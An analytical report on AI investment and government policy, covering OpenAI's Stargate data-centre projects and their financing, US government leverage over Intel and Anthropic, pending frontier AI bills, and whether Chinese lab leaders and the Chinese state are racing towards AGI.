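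OpenAI had wanted something similar before Trump's election. BeBeez reports that OpenAI first tried to persuade Microsoft to build a $100 billion, five-gigawatt data centre, but that the talks failed in 2024 because Microsoft was wary of spending so much on a growing rival. Work at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, also began before the announcement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks construction through satellite images and company filings, dates the start of land clearing to May 2024, when Biden was president.

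Private companies paid for the Abilene site. The developer, Crusoe, and the investment firm Blue Owl raised $15 billion in debt and equity, JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion in loans, and Oracle committed about $40 billion for Nvidia chips, according to TechSpot. Private companies also decided the site's size. OpenAI planned to expand it from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighbouring site instead.

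The $500 billion was never a single fund. In mid-2025 the joint venture had reportedly signed no contracts, and Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Jander (2026) notes in *What's Up with the Stargate Project?* that OpenAI uses the name for all its major data centre projects. By September 2025 those projects, which included OpenAI's contract with Oracle, added up to nearly seven gigawatts and more than $400 billion of planned investment over three years (Fortune, 2025).

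Much less was running by late 2026. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were working by November, which would give the finished site 824 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI puts the site's cost at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500 billion and less than Oracle's original commitment for chips alone.

Six other American sites were under construction in April, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), and five of them were due to be finished at the end of 2028. One of these, in Shackelford County, Texas, should eventually cost $53 billion, but it had no computing power online in July, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* shows. The whole programme could still finish by 2029, though Jander describes delays, local opposition and difficulties at Oracle.

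The government has contributed much more to OpenAI's largest project. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to lease a campus of about eight gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio, for 20 years. Part of the campus is on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. The Department of Energy is leasing that site to an affiliate of SB Energy, the SoftBank company that will build and own the campus (Department of Energy, 2026). Most of the power is to come from new gas plants, which have $33.3 billion of Japanese funding. According to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*, the Trump administration presented the plants as the centrepiece of a trade deal that could bring up to $550 billion of Japanese capital to the United States.

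This is state direction, even though American taxpayers aren't providing the $33.3 billion. Japan promised the investment in return for lower tariffs, so the administration was using trade policy to steer foreign money towards power for data centres. OpenAI needs that power more for the later stages of its campus. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely from existing electrical infrastructure, but the other 90% of the campus needs new power plants and transmission lines.

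Private companies still carry most of the financial risk. In Ohio, SB Energy has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and for a faster clean-up of the site. Nvidia, which supplies AI chips, will reportedly cover SB Energy's losses on a sale, up to $105 billion, if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else wants the campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a backstop for AI financing. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Altman said OpenAI didn't want government guarantees.

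OpenAI says it based the capacity on its "projected long-term needs for frontier training and growing demand for our products". These reasons combine conviction and market demand, and they don't include a government target.

### Would the companies have built without the government?

The main evidence that the state follows the firms is timing. Capital expenditure by the four biggest spenders grew by 63% in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and by 67% in 2025. Their plans for 2026 imply growth of about 78%. The tax law and the Action Plan may have contributed to the acceleration, but cloud orders were also growing quickly, and the boom had gained most of its momentum before either policy. The companies had also lobbied for much of the support they received.

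The companies also depend on what the government chooses not to do, which a count of subsidies misses. In April 2025 Trump exempted servers and chips from his new tariffs. A 10% tariff on $300 billion of imported equipment would have cost the companies $30 billion a year, nearly as much as the generous estimate of total public support above. The exemption shows that the government could slow the build-out without having paid for it, though it would be odd to call it a subsidy, since the administration had created the cost itself. The same is true of the Ohio campus, which the government could slow without having paid for it because most of the campus can't open without new power.

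The claim that companies need protection from regulation is weaker. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban's supporters warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it, but Congress did not enact it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still raised their spending plans later that year, so they evidently did not need the ban in order to invest. They may have expected the federal government to block state laws in some other way, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

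Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further and argues that regulation can attract investment. He says clear rules reduce uncertainty, while uncertain liability paralyses companies. For example, he credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, which usually limit what a company may emit rather than determine whether it may sell its product. A lab that has to wait for permission to release a model faces a different problem, even if the rules are clear.

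### Pressure on Intel and Anthropic

Public money gives the government power over the companies that take it. In March 2025 Trump said he would renegotiate CHIPS Act awards. Micron and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, then announced larger investments in the United States, and Micron's award grew by $275 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*.

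Stan (2026), in *'Rejection will have consequences'*, reports that the government obtained its 10% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion in grants that the company had already won. Court papers suggest that officials treated the stake as non-negotiable. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) explains that the papers come from a lawsuit that an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, brought against the company's board and the Commerce Department. A judge was due to hear the case on December 10, 2026.

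Anthropic had much less public money to lose. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of military work. An appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

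The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings and reports that the appeals decision still stood in mid-November.

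There is little sign that the designation reduced investment. Anthropic's computing bill and revenue kept growing fast in the third quarter of 2026. In November the company raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It might have raised or spent more without the dispute. But if the government were directing AI spending, a company it had blacklisted should have had trouble expanding, whereas Anthropic was growing faster than almost any other company.

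A broader ban could have done far more damage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic gets computing power and customers through them. If the Pentagon could make them choose between its contracts and Anthropic, Anthropic could lose the ability to run Claude at all. The designation gives other labs a reason to accept the military's terms. Accepting them could change how the labs let customers use their models without changing how many data centres they build.

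### How the bills before Congress would affect spending

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. If a new model usually stays ahead of its rivals for nine months, a lab that waited three months for approval could lose a third of that lead. American competitors would face the same wait, so the order among them might not change, but a Chinese lab that released its models abroad could gain three months on all of them. Companies could still use their data centres to serve older models during the wait, so the rule would reduce the reward for being first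 more than it reduced ordinary revenue. It would matter most to leaders who were spending out of conviction.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Such limits would directly reduce the value of a larger training cluster. The draft would also make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others, a cost that would rise as more people used the models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably affect budgets least unless the regulator blocked a model.

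Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, a few months before most of the Stargate sites are due to be finished. Companies would have paid for much of that capacity before they knew how capable a model they could train with it.

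## Do Chinese lab leaders hold the same belief?

Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they are trying to build AGI. Two of them, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba, expect AI to surpass human ability by improving itself, a route many American lab leaders also describe. But Chinese leaders may be in less of a hurry than the Americans. They seldom say when they expect AGI, and Liang doubts that the first company to build it could keep most of the profit.

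### What they have said

| Leader | View | When |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | AGI is the company's only main line of work | May 2026 |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | AGI appears inevitable, and superintelligence will follow | September 2025 |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | AGI is the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years | By early 2025 |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Zhipu does AGI research related to superintelligence and aims to lead the world | By early 2025 |
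| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | The road to AGI is like the Long March | By early 2025 |
| Robin Li, Baidu | Today's best AI is far from AGI, and we don't yet know how to get there | By early 2025 |
| Liang Rubo, ByteDance | The company was slow to notice GPT | January 2024 |
| Pony Ma, Tencent | AI is comparable to the industrial revolution, but launching a month early matters little | May 2023 |

ChinaTalk gathered the statements by Yang, Tang, Yan and Li in early 2025, so any of the four may have changed their minds since. None of the eight statements gives a date by which AGI should arrive, whereas Altman, Musk and Hassabis have all given one. Liang Wenfeng came closest in July 2024, when he told an interviewer that AGI could take two, five or ten years but would come in our lifetimes. Dates matter because p in the investment rule is the chance that transformative AI arrives while new equipment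 is still useful. A leader who is certain that AGI will arrive within 30 years, and thinks each year equally likely, gives it only a 20% chance of arriving during a server's six-year life.

Yan's comparison to the Long March suggests a long wait. The march was the Communist army's year-long retreat across China in 1934–35, and Chinese speakers refer to it to praise endurance.

Pony Ma accepted that AI would be transformative but saw little value in being early. A leader with that view would set V low and let others go first. Consistent with this, Tencent first applied AI to its existing businesses, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). Sun (2026) reports that Yao Shunyu, who joined Tencent from OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that AI's main task had moved from finding methods to finding problems. That view suits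 Tencent, which already has a huge messaging service and many games in which to look for problems.

Liang Rubo told ByteDance's staff that they had begun discussing GPT only in 2023, years after the best Chinese AI model start-ups had opened. He was complaining that the company had missed what its competitors had seen, which a leader can regret without believing in AGI.

By January 2026, industry leaders commonly talked about AGI. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), Tang, Yao and Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, all spoke at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next, just after Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong.

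### Liang Wenfeng's talk to investors

The fullest recent statement by any Chinese lab leader comes from a leaked transcript. Liang met with investors for almost four hours in May 2026, during DeepSeek's first outside funding round, and the transcript spread online in July. DeepSeek did not respond to an inquiry about it from 刘 (2026) for *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, but 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that investors in DeepSeek confirmed its contents. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had already reported the main message of the meeting in May.

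Liang compared progress towards AGI to climbing a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. The step for 2026 was agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Next comes continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from its work as an employee does. Liang thinks such a model could do everything people can do, including developing its own successor, and he calls this point a singularity. Robots that do housework and care for the elderly would come afterwards. He described the sequence as a conjecture. An investor asked when continual learning would arrive, and he answered that researchers all over the world were working on it.

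He was firmer about the outcome, saying that DeepSeek would certainly achieve AGI as long as its team stayed together. He ruled out work on video generation because he thought it had little to do with intelligence. He said consumer and business products were a step toward AGI, but that DeepSeek didn't need to put much effort into them.

Liang was raising money when he said this, which makes it weaker evidence than his earlier statements. But much of what he told investors was unlikely to please them. He said that DeepSeek was a long way from turning fully to commercial work, that it would keep giving its best models away, and that it would not try to maximise profit. One investor who admired the company told Liu that his firm had not invested, partly because it couldn't see how DeepSeek would make money or how investors would recoup their investment. If Liang had been talking about AGI only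 to sell shares, he would have had reason to promise investors more.

Liang's view of competition differs sharply from Zuckerberg's. He said model companies could not take most of AI's profits because there were too many of them, and that three or four competitors would be enough to start a price war in China. He expected Anthropic's lead in coding to disappear soon. He said AI might come to account for 10% of GDP, and that anyone who tried to keep all of that would be left behind.

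If Liang is right, V, the value of being at the frontier, is small, but a company still has a reason to be in the business. A company that collected 1% of an AI market worth 10% of the world's output would take in about $110 billion a year. Someone who expects this should want a good lab but doesn't need to ruin the company to get six months ahead of its rivals.

Liang does want to catch up with the United States. He said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind and had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). 林's *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (2026) reports that he hoped to cut the gap to six months and then three while using a fraction of the computing power. Some in Silicon Valley argued about whether larger models had stopped bringing gains, but Liang said DeepSeek had never had enough chips to test this.

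Liang also had a commercial fallback: if AI stopped improving, he said, selling access to the existing models could support a listed company. DeepSeek sets its prices so that a batch of servers pays for itself in ten months. If the servers last five years, they bring in six times what they cost, before subtracting the costs of electricity and research. DeepSeek can therefore justify buying servers for its customers even if AGI never arrives, and Liang's conviction about AGI mainly affects its research spending.

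### Eddie Wu's superintelligence speech

Wu made the case for superintelligence on September 24, 2025, at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou. He said that achieving AGI "now appears inevitable" but would be only a beginning. He said AGI would free people from as much as 80% of routine tasks, and superintelligence would then cure diseases, invent materials and perhaps make interstellar travel possible.

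He described three stages:

1. **Learning from humans.** Models acquire general intelligence from the text people have put online, and learn to converse and reason.
2. **Assisting humans.** Models learn to use tools and write software, so they can break a complex goal into steps and carry them out. KrASIA places the industry roughly here in 2025.
3. **Surpassing humans.** Models improve themselves and become superintelligent.

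Wu thought the last stage would require two breakthroughs, but he did not say when it would come. One is access to raw data from the physical world, which AI mostly knows through people's summaries. For example, a carmaker plans next year's model from surveys and meetings, but a superintelligence with all the data from the cars could design a far better one. The other is self-learning, in which a model builds the infrastructure for its own retraining and upgrades its own architecture. Millions of small corrections would add up to a system that evolves by itself.

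Wu then presented Alibaba's plan to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years as preparation for the superintelligence era. Alibaba had announced the plan in February, seven months before the speech, and Wu had named AGI as the company's ultimate goal around that time. In the speech, he gave a fuller reason for the existing plan.

In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025), the writer Afra Wang said the speech was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. It was also unusual for Wu, who rarely speaks in public and is reputed to be the most mysterious of Alibaba's 18 founders. Wang admitted that much of his vision would sound derivative in California, but she thought it significant that a large Chinese company was offering a grand vision of the future at all.

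Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, republished her essay as *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* and added a more sceptical introduction. He found Wu's delivery sincere, but he thought the jump in Alibaba's shares on its cloud growth and renewed promise to spend "probably has more explanatory power" than anything else. Executives had already seen from the valuations of Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle that investors would pay for ambitious AI plans.

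Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose by more than 9% during the day, to their highest since October 2021. Because the rise came after the speech, Schneider's explanation works only if Wu expected a rise, which is plausible. It is harder to tell what investors were rewarding, because Alibaba also released seven models that day and KrASIA attributed the jump to the company's aggressive investment.

Wu's later statements give Wang's reading some support. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports that at the same conference in September 2026, Wu named recursive self-improvement as the path to superintelligence. He presented it as already under way, though a year earlier he had placed it in a future stage. Alibaba said its Qwen3.8-Max model had run its own experiments for more than a month without human involvement and completed 33 useful rounds of improvement. The model's score on an index of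 AI ability rose from 40 to 45, but Alibaba also used other training methods, so self-improvement may explain only part of the gain.

If Wu talked about superintelligence mainly to please shareholders, he should have stressed it when he presented Alibaba's results. *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时* (叶, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he instead told investors that building AI data centres was the only way to win market share quickly. This is weak evidence against Schneider, because investors watch the conference too. After Wu announced there that Alibaba would operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, Citi analysts raised their forecasts of Alibaba's spending.

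Wang and Schneider partly address different questions. Wang argues persuasively that a Chinese executive could now say such things, and Schneider suggests why one might want to. Wu could be sincere and still have chosen a good moment to speak.

Wu's 2026 argument for growth doesn't depend on a particular date or a single winner. He said machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people and might eventually do 1,000 times as much as people, an increase of at least 33,000-fold. He described intelligence as "a commodity supplied at scale", according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). Companies that sell a commodity usually compete on price and capacity, so Wu has a reason to build a lot but less reason to be first. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, was openly hedging. Ye (2026), in *‘We’re all in’*, summarises his approach as investing in every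 layer of AI and working out the winners later.

### The "faith gap"

Wang sees a "faith gap" between Chinese and American technologists. In China, she writes, people constantly talk about AGI but don't believe in it. She thinks Silicon Valley treats technology as a force with a direction of its own, while Chinese technologists treat it as a tool. China's strength in manufacturing encourages founders to build hardware, consumer apps and cheap models instead of arguing about superintelligence.

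Her evidence includes what she saw during five weeks in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2025. She found an ordinary air conditioner with a DeepSeek label and a "smart mirror" that checked whether visitors had put on their sunscreen evenly. She thought some companies were adding AI to their products to satisfy government policy and qualify for funding. A professor at a research institute in Shanghai's half-empty "AI Town" told her the project was "just real estate."

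These observations show that many people in China used the language of AI without expecting AI to transform anything, but they are weaker evidence of what the people who run the leading labs believe. It would be fairer to compare Liang with Amodei, and the air conditioner with the many American products that now include a chatbot. Some American executives with very large AI budgets, such as Jassy, don't promote AGI either.

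The gap probably mattered more among investors. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, had called believers in AGI delusional and saw no point in talking to Chinese AI start-ups. ChinaTalk recounts that in February 2025, after DeepSeek's success, he said the company was "almost making me believe in AGI". Founders who meet investors with Zhu's earlier views will learn to talk about products, whatever they privately believe.

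Some lab leaders may also appear not to believe in AGI because their companies lack the money and chips to build it. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI backed away from training foundation models, and Lee said in January 2025 that only the largest companies could afford to keep training the biggest ones. A company in that position will naturally emphasise applications, though its leader may still expect a richer company to build AGI.

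### Why founders stopped making predictions

Chinese founders also had reason to fear attention. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. The authorities then stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, from going public in what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. In 2021 they began a campaign against what they called the disorderly expansion of capital. They investigated the ride-hailing company Didi soon after it listed in New York and later fined it $1.2 billion. New rules destroyed most of the private tutoring industry. Wang Xing, who runs the delivery company Meituan, drew scrutiny for posting a Tang dynasty poem that readers took as criticism of the state.

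Afra Wang writes that large companies then stopped describing grand futures and talked about compliance and stability instead. Silence from a Chinese founder is therefore weaker evidence of disbelief than silence from an American one. In the earlier example, the probability that a leader will profess a belief in AGI is 0.9 for a believer and 0.6 for a non-believer. If those figures apply to Americans, a listener who starts at even odds and hears nothing should lower the chance that the leader believes from 50% to 20%. If fear reduces the probabilities in China to 0.3 and 0.1, the same silence should lower it only to 44%.

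On those invented numbers, a Chinese leader who talks about AGI provides better evidence than an American one. A listener who starts at 50% should move to 75% after hearing the Chinese leader, but only to 60% after hearing the American. This advantage shrank after early 2025. DeepSeek's success, and its founder's meetings with the country's leaders, made ambition in AI look patriotic, and investors began to reward it, so sceptics had more reason to talk about AGI too.

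Fear of the authorities can't explain every cautious statement. Ma got into trouble for attacking regulators, not for predicting the future of technology. Robin Li said openly that AGI was far away, which is direct evidence of doubt.

Liang's leaked talk suggests that speaking could still harm a lab in 2026. Days after his remarks about competition with the United States went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors that it was suspending its second funding round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that the leak caused the pause. DeepSeek completed the round by October and raised twice what it had planned, so any harm was temporary.

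### Who pays for the labs

Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek until 2026. This freed him from investors like Zhu and let him hire researchers for work that might never earn anything. In 2024 he said that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but the American ban on advanced chips was.

Other Chinese lab leaders who believed in AGI had to persuade outside investors, and they raised little compared with OpenAI. According to ChinaTalk's figures from early 2025, Alibaba and Tencent had put $341 million into Zhipu and Alibaba had put $1 billion into Moonshot, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. No major Chinese start-up with outside investors was worth more than $3.3 billion. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, could believe that AGI was the only thing worth doing and still lack the money to build a cluster like OpenAI's.

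By mid-2026, money was much easier to raise. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) gives June valuations for the other three start-ups. DeepSeek's latest valuation comes from company records in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (Yicai Global, 2026).

| Start-up | Where its money has come from | Value in 2026 |
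|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer; then Liang, Tencent, the battery maker CATL, state-owned firms and others | $92bn in November |
| Zhipu | Alibaba, Tencent and state-led funds; listed in Hong Kong | $95bn in June |
| Moonshot | Private investors, including Alibaba | $30bn in June |
| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong | $18bn in June |

A stock market listing gives a lab a new way to raise money to act on its leader's beliefs. At its June value, Zhipu could have raised nearly $5 billion by issuing new shares worth 5% of the company, about 14 times what Alibaba and Tencent had invested in it by early 2025. But the amount a lab can raise this way depends on its share price, and by October Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares had fallen sharply, partly because early investors had become free to sell.

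DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in its first round, which closed in June. Liang supplied about 20 billion of it, Tencent 10 billion and CATL 5 billion. Every investor except a national AI fund had to put its money into an entity that Liang holds, give up its votes and keep its shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. Outside investors therefore did not yet have much power to overrule Liang. 林 reports that DeepSeek was preparing to list in Shanghai in 2027. After a listing, public shareholders might expect more attention to profit.

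DeepSeek's second funding round raised 105.5 billion yuan, nearly $16 billion, from almost 30 investors. The Information first reported the story in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and 智东西 relayed the details in Chinese. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan, and CATL and its chairman together invested the same amount. Other investors included the phone maker Vivo, the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. Companies like these may want a supplier or a customer, so their investment doesn't show that they expect AGI.

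DeepSeek doubled the size of this round partly because chips were getting more expensive and partly to prepare for a possible AI crash. Over the four months of fundraising, the Chinese price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. Liang had told investors that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 GB300 chips, which are closely related to the B300. Servers with that many B300s would have cost about 94 billion yuan at the earlier price, less than DeepSeek raised in the round, and 119 billion at the later price, more than it raised. At a fifth of the later price, an American founder with Liang's beliefs and money could have bought the same chips for 24 billion yuan, about half of DeepSeek's first round.

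State-owned investors supplied 2% of DeepSeek's first funding round and 27% of its second. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. The national AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan. The second-round investors together hold 17.3% of the company, so the state-owned ones own a little under 5%.

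## Is the Chinese state trying to reach AGI first?

State-owned companies' stake of a little under 5% in DeepSeek doesn't show that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first, and neither do several Chinese lab leaders' statements that they want to build it. A government can want AGI in the way it wants nuclear fusion, as a long-term goal worth some research money, without believing that a lead of a few months would be decisive. A government that is racing should show urgency in its spending.

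### The main policy documents

China's leaders have given AI more attention over the past decade, but none of their four most important statements on it sets a date for AGI.

| Document | Closest it comes to AGI | Dated goals |
|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | Theories of 通用 ("general" or "common") AI models, as one research topic among dozens | World-leading AI by 2030 |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | A call to develop 通用人工智能 | None |
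| "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | Research on several routes to better models | Use of AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | A call to explore paths towards 通用人工智能 | None for AGI |

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The planners also wanted a first-mover advantage, but China could meet the industrial target without AGI, and it seems to have done so five years early. An official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the core industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate adds that the government spent only $300 million on its AI "megaproject",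 split among dozens of small research projects.

The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party, first used the term 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) then made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain–computer interfaces. The projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about 1% of the number in the largest American clusters of the time.

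AI Plus is a programme to spread AI throughout the economy. The State Council (2025) called for research along several technical paths, more efficient training methods and very large computing clusters. A government that wanted AGI would ask for all of these, but the State Council set no deadlines for them. Its numerical targets are for adoption, and China could reach 90% use of AI phones and agents with the technology it already has.

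One sentence in China's Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 encourages work on several kinds of AI and ends with a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in a forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The poster points out that this is less than half a sentence in a 140-page document and infers that the drafters don't understand what AGI would mean. The drafters may instead understand this but not expect AGI by 2030.

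Policy analysts mostly agree that the plan's wording on AGI is cautious. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the mention of AGI the first explicit one in a major national policy document, but treats "exploring" as a hedge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds no sign of a near-term timeline or of confidence in any single route. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the writer Johanna Costigan compares the plan with the government's annual work report from the same month, which leaves AGI out. Officials thought AGI belonged in a five-year plan but didn't include it in the year's tasks.

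China's leaders do see AI as a contest. Martin Chorzempa, an economist in the same forum, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He also quotes the plan's references to "fierce international competition". In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. But he was talking about chips, software, data and industrial uses as well as basic research, and a country could lead in those areas without being the first to build AGI.

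Xi sounded different in his speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, which Xinhua published as *Full text* (2026). He made four recommendations, on open innovation, human control of AI, cultural diversity and global governance, and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He was addressing foreign guests and had a diplomatic reason to avoid talk of racing, so the speech is weak evidence about his aims.

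### What 通用人工智能 means

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the argument over translation is a distraction. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

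That is good evidence of what Chinese researchers mean, but officials may use the word more loosely. A couple of months after the 2023 Politburo meeting, an article in the party newspaper, People's Daily, explained that specialised AI does one kind of task, while 通用 AI does many and was still at an early stage. ChinaTalk's Skeptic gives the article a lot of weight because party media usually clarify important announcements in the following months.

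However, in February 2025 People's Daily also ran an article closer to the American idea, by Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI. Gao wrote that the world was moving from "weak" to "strong" AI. Strong AI usually means a machine with something like human intelligence. He also called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers. Neither article establishes what the Politburo meant.

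Translations of the 2017 plan differ on whether it mentions general intelligence. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* translates one of the plan's research topics as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", and concludes that general intelligence was a core target from the start. DigiChina's translators rendered the same phrase as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The phrase comes at the end of a list of big data topics, and a national goal would be unlikely to appear there.

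Another passage in the plan supports Jamestown's case more strongly. It calls for hybrid human-machine systems whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Because those systems would include people, even this goal is some distance from AGI.

In some of Jamestown's local examples, 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") probably refers to chatbots and other models that companies could already buy, rather than to AGI, because the examples are competitions that rewarded uses of AI. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" for more than 120 enterprises, and Anhui province held a similar one for more than 300 teams.

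The Five-Year Plan is harder to read that way. It mentions general-purpose large models separately, and the government would have little reason to explore paths towards something that Chinese companies were already selling. In this sentence, the term probably means more capable AI that doesn't exist yet. The translation dispute therefore matters less for the newest document than for the older ones, but "explore" is still a weak commitment.

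### What public money can buy

| Programme | Size | Period | What it may buy | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third "Big Fund" | 344bn yuan ($47bn) | Up to 15 years from 2024 | Shares in chip makers and their suppliers | Unclear |
| National AI fund | 60bn yuan ($9bn) | From 2025 | Shares in AI companies | 2bn yuan in DeepSeek; total unclear |
| Bank of China programme | 1tn yuan ($140bn) | Five years from January 2025 | Loans, shares, bonds, insurance and leasing across the AI industry | Unclear |
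| National data-centre network | About 2tn yuan ($295bn) | Five years | Data centres, mostly with Chinese technology | Still a draft in June 2026 |
| Local computing subsidies | No single total | Varies by city and province | Cheaper electricity and computing | Unclear |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | About 30 leading scientists recruited; budget unclear | Since 2020 | Research on AGI | Unclear |

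The Big Fund is the state's main vehicle for investing in semiconductors. The registered capital of its third round is about one and a half times the total that the United States has awarded in CHIPS Act grants. Like those grants, the fund mostly helps chip makers. More Chinese chips would eventually help Chinese labs, but, as ChinaTalk's Skeptic says, ordinary economic or military goals would justify the fund even if nobody in Beijing believed in AGI.

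The national AI fund can invest in AI labs. MIIT said in October 2026 that the fund had invested in a batch of projects, and the headline of Caixin's English report describes it as backing model developers. It invested 1 billion yuan in each DeepSeek round, according to 智东西. Those investments used about 3% of the fund's capital and made up 1.3% of what DeepSeek raised. The Big Fund was one of the national AI fund's founding partners, so adding the two funds together counts some money twice.

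Even the whole fund of 60 billion yuan would not pay for a leading effort to build AGI. At the prices DeepSeek faced in autumn 2026, it would buy roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, about half the number Liang Wenfeng wanted for a model as large as the biggest American ones.

The Bank of China's trillion-yuan programme is much larger. The head of Zhipu co-chaired the event where the bank announced it, and the bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large AI models a strategic pillar of national security. Ge named computing centres in China's eight official data-centre hubs as a priority, but the programme also covers robots, low-altitude aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials. The Skeptic doubts that cautious state banks would risk much of the money on AGI.

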